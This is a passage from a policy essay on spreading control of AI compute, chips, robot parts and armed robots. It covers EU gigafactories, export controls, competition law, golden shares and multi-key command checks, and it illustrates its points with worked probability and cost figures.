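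Some likely bidders doubt that anyone wants to rent the computing capacity. According to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, industry experts say that very few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. They put current demand at about 30% for training and 70% for running finished models, while the tender requires an even split. Open models could raise demand, because a firm that downloads one needs somewhere to run it. Spare capacity is also some insurance, since a published design is most useful when someone outside the leader's control has idle machines. But private investors won't pay for that insurance, so taxpayers may have to cover more than the 35% limit officials have set.

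A more basic objection is that the chips remain American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. According to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, the EU has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders get the chips. If the United States stopped sales, the installed chips would keep working, which is an advantage over renting from an American cloud company. But if chips last five years, Europe would need 120,000 new ones a year just to keep 600,000 in service. The gigafactories would give Europe time to find another supplier, but no other supplier can currently fill such an order.

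Dispersed ownership is easier to arrange. The AI gigafactories should be in at least seven countries, and the bidders range from telephone companies to banks. One group described in TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* wants to split its gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, partly to avoid depending on any one site or supplier.

### Making parts outside the dominant country

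A new parts plant has to survive against an established supplier that can undercut it. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan. The following year a Japanese state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer. Over roughly the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth supply fell from about 90% to about 60%. Japan became safer, but slowly, and still depends heavily on China for the heavier elements that keep hot magnets working.

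The American company Molycorp tried to revive the main US rare-earth mine at about the same time and went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. MP Materials now owns that mine, and the US government's 2025 agreement to support its new magnet plant is meant to prevent a repeat. For ten years, the Defense Department guarantees the company at least $110 per kilogram for its main magnet material. If the market price fell to $60, the government would pay the other $50.

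Taxpayers therefore pay most when Chinese suppliers are cheapest, and the guarantee could keep an inefficient plant open. But a manufacturer that lost its Chinese supply, as Tesla did, would have another source of magnets, and China would have less to gain from threatening to withhold them.

When a government concentrates drone orders in a few companies, they can gain experience and lower their prices, but fewer makers remain. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, announced in December 2025 with a budget of about $1 billion, planned to buy 30,000 small attack drones from 12 companies at about $5,000 each in its first round, and 150,000 from five companies at about $2,300 each in its last. The government could partly offset the loss of makers by buying the rights to the best designs and giving them to the losing companies. In a war, those companies could then switch to making a proven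 drone, provided they could get motors.

China has had the most success with robots. Casado and Neuberger report that many Chinese cities let robot companies deduct all their research costs from tax and pay them generous subsidies, though they think intense competition and nearby customers mattered more. They want the United States to build a robot supply chain with Germany, Japan and South Korea, and warn that these allies are losing ground. A Chinese company bought KUKA, a big German robot maker, in 2016, and Germany tightened its rules on foreign investment only after approving the sale.

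The allied supply chain is still a proposal, and its supporters would profit from it. Casado and Neuberger's firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has invested in Mind Robotics, which wants to put AI-driven robots into factories. Even so, a customer in Brazil or Kenya would be better off with an American-led group of suppliers as well as a Chinese one, as long as the two groups didn't agree to refuse the same customers.

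Open designs would help these new plants mainly by giving their future staff practice. An engineer who has built and repaired a robot from a public design, such as Berkeley's, would already have some of the practical skill that documents leave out. She would still have a lot to learn about making thousands of robots with consistent accuracy.

### Keeping chips from a rival

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but buyers have found ways around the rules. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a case in which, according to American prosecutors, smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies. Other Chinese customers rented chips in countries such as Malaysia, so they didn't have to bring any into China.

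The Trump administration tried to close both routes on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send the most powerful chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and data centres that use American chips must check their customers more carefully. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) calls the rules the latest step to stop China from training its best models on American chips. It is too early to know how well the new rules work. The older controls didn't stop Moonshot from building Kimi K3, although they probably limited how many copies Chinese companies could run.

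These controls may protect the United States from China while concentrating capacity at home. Suppose the world makes 100 chips, of which American companies buy 60, Chinese companies 20 and everyone else 20. If a ban removes the Chinese buyers and the others split all 100 chips in the same proportions as before, the American companies get 75. If everyone else has to wait for licences, the American share rises further.

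Supporters of controls, including Anthropic, can reply that American law can restrain American companies but not the Chinese army. This is a good reason to prefer that companies in a working democracy stay ahead. It is less convincing if the government that issues the licences is the group people fear, and it offers little to Brazil, which now needs Washington's permission to catch up.

Open weights weaken chip export controls in one respect, because a Chinese developer who downloads a good American model doesn't need the chips to train it. Open weights also help other countries get more use out of the chips they have while they wait for licences.

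### Competition law and duties to supply

Competition authorities act fastest when they can stop a company before it acquires a chokepoint. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the purchase in December 2021, fearing that Nvidia would use Arm to hold back Nvidia's rivals. The companies dropped the deal two months later, and Arm still sells its designs to Nvidia's competitors.

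Dealing with power that a company already has takes longer. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the judge didn't order remedies until September 2025. A factory owner who doubled capacity every year would have expanded it about thirtyfold in that time. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. American competition law also generally leaves a company alone if it became dominant just by building more factories than anyone else.

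Requiring an owner to supply other companies can work without breaking up the owner. A group of railways once controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis, a chokepoint for traffic crossing the Mississippi. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered the group to admit competing railways on equal terms. A similar rule for robots would require the owner of the only motor factory to sell to every robot maker. But American courts have become much more reluctant to impose such duties, and no country seems to have a general one for robot parts.

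Some narrower duties are already in force in Europe. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 they can't charge for the switch. From July 2026, another EU law requires makers of products such as washing machines, phones and servers to repair them and offer spare parts at reasonable prices. The law doesn't cover humanoid robots. If it did, owners could require the maker to sell them parts such as motors, which a public repair manual can't provide. Buterin's idea of compelling leaders to share their technology would also make the designs available.

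A duty to supply doesn't make more parts. If a factory can make 100,000 motors and customers order 400,000, a regulator could give each customer a quarter of its order, but customers would soon learn to order four times what they need. The regulator could instead allocate motors by past purchases, but that would shut out newcomers, whom the duty was supposed to help. The regulator would probably have to reserve some motors for newcomers, and established firms would lobby against that.

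### Shared ownership

A state or the public can also own part of a company and use the votes that come with that stake. In June 2025 the US government allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in return for a "golden share", which lets the government veto decisions such as moving production abroad. Press reports say that within months U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the government threatened to use its veto.

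But the company's charter gives these powers to Donald Trump, or someone he chooses, while he is president. So a measure that restrains the owners of steel plants has increased one man's power over them. A golden share in a robot maker would be safer if several independent bodies held it and could inspect the robots' software before voting.

A stake with little voting power does less harm but also less good. The US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so Intel's managers have little reason to fear it.

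### Who may command armed robots

Existing law mostly limits what armed forces may do and places few limits on how many machines one person may direct. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the army as a police force unless Congress has authorised it. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had broken this law by using troops in Los Angeles, and the government appealed. The ruling came almost three months after the deployment began, and loyal robots could seize a capital in much less time.

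The Pentagon also has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before the armed forces develop and field them. A future defence secretary could change the policy without asking Congress. The policy also allows one person to command 10,000 robots, provided that person exercises judgment.

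Nuclear forces have a stricter check, though it mainly restrains people at the bottom of the chain of command. No American officer can launch a nuclear missile alone, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's approval, and the officers' job is to carry it out.

Forethought proposes checks that would apply to those at the top. It recommends that armed forces buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to take control. As far as is publicly known, no country has made the second recommendation law.

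One remedy would be to divide the authority to give certain orders. Suppose five officials each hold a digital key, and robots act against citizens only if at least three of them approve. If each official has a 20% chance of approving an illegal order and they decide independently, the order passes about 6% of the time. If each approves a lawful order 95% of the time, it almost always passes, and if an enemy kills two officials, the other three can still approve orders. Requiring all five keys would block nearly every illegal order, but also about 23% of lawful ones.

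The keys offer little protection if one person can appoint and dismiss all five officials. They also have to be required for software updates, or whoever controls the updates can remove the check. Publishing the code that checks the keys would let outsiders look for a way around it, while the keys stayed secret. Attackers could also study the code, so an army might prefer to show it only to inspectors from the legislature and the courts.

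Buying from several makers limits what a hacker or a disloyal supplier can do. In the earlier example of a state with 10,000 robot soldiers, a hacker won by seizing 3,000 of them and disabling 4,500 more. If three makers had each supplied a third of the robots and used separate software, a flaw in one maker's product would give her at most 3,333. Under the square law, the other 6,667 robots would defeat those and have about 5,800 left.

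This protection would make robots more expensive, because each maker would have only a third of the production experience of a single supplier. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, each maker's latest robot would cost about 42% more than the single supplier's. The makers could avoid much of that extra cost by sharing their manufacturing methods and their motor and gear designs, while keeping their control software separate. Openness would then reduce the cost of the protection, though openness alone can't provide it.

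### When more owners mean more danger

Every new owner of powerful machines is also someone who might misuse them. If each owner has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and the chances are independent, then:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − 0.999^(number of owners)

With ten owners the chance of a disaster is about 1% a year, and with a thousand it is about 63%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that other owners might help stop a disaster. But they illustrate why spreading capacity further isn't always safer. Going from one owner to ten independent ones removes much of the danger that a single owner will dominate everyone else, while increasing the number to a thousand reduces that danger less and may make a disaster much more likely.

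The ability to attack from long range, for example, has already spread. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil plants and briefly cut the country's output by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. A few decades earlier, such an attack would have required a capable air force. A government that helps hundreds of companies learn to make drones is better protected against a blockade, but it also has hundreds of places from which drones, parts and trained workers can reach a group like the Houthis.

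Some attacks, such as computer attacks and perhaps those with biological weapons, require little industrial equipment. Public funding for factories adds little to the risk of such attacks, but publishing a sufficiently capable AI model could add a lot.

Public computing power is a partial remedy. The operator of a public data centre could host the most dangerous models, let approved researchers study them in detail, and stop a customer who seemed to be planning an attack. This would give outsiders most of the benefits of inspection without giving everyone the weights. But the operator would decide whom to approve, and a repressive government would be tempted to exclude its critics. With gigafactories in at least seven countries, a researcher or a terrorist turned away by one operator could apply to another.
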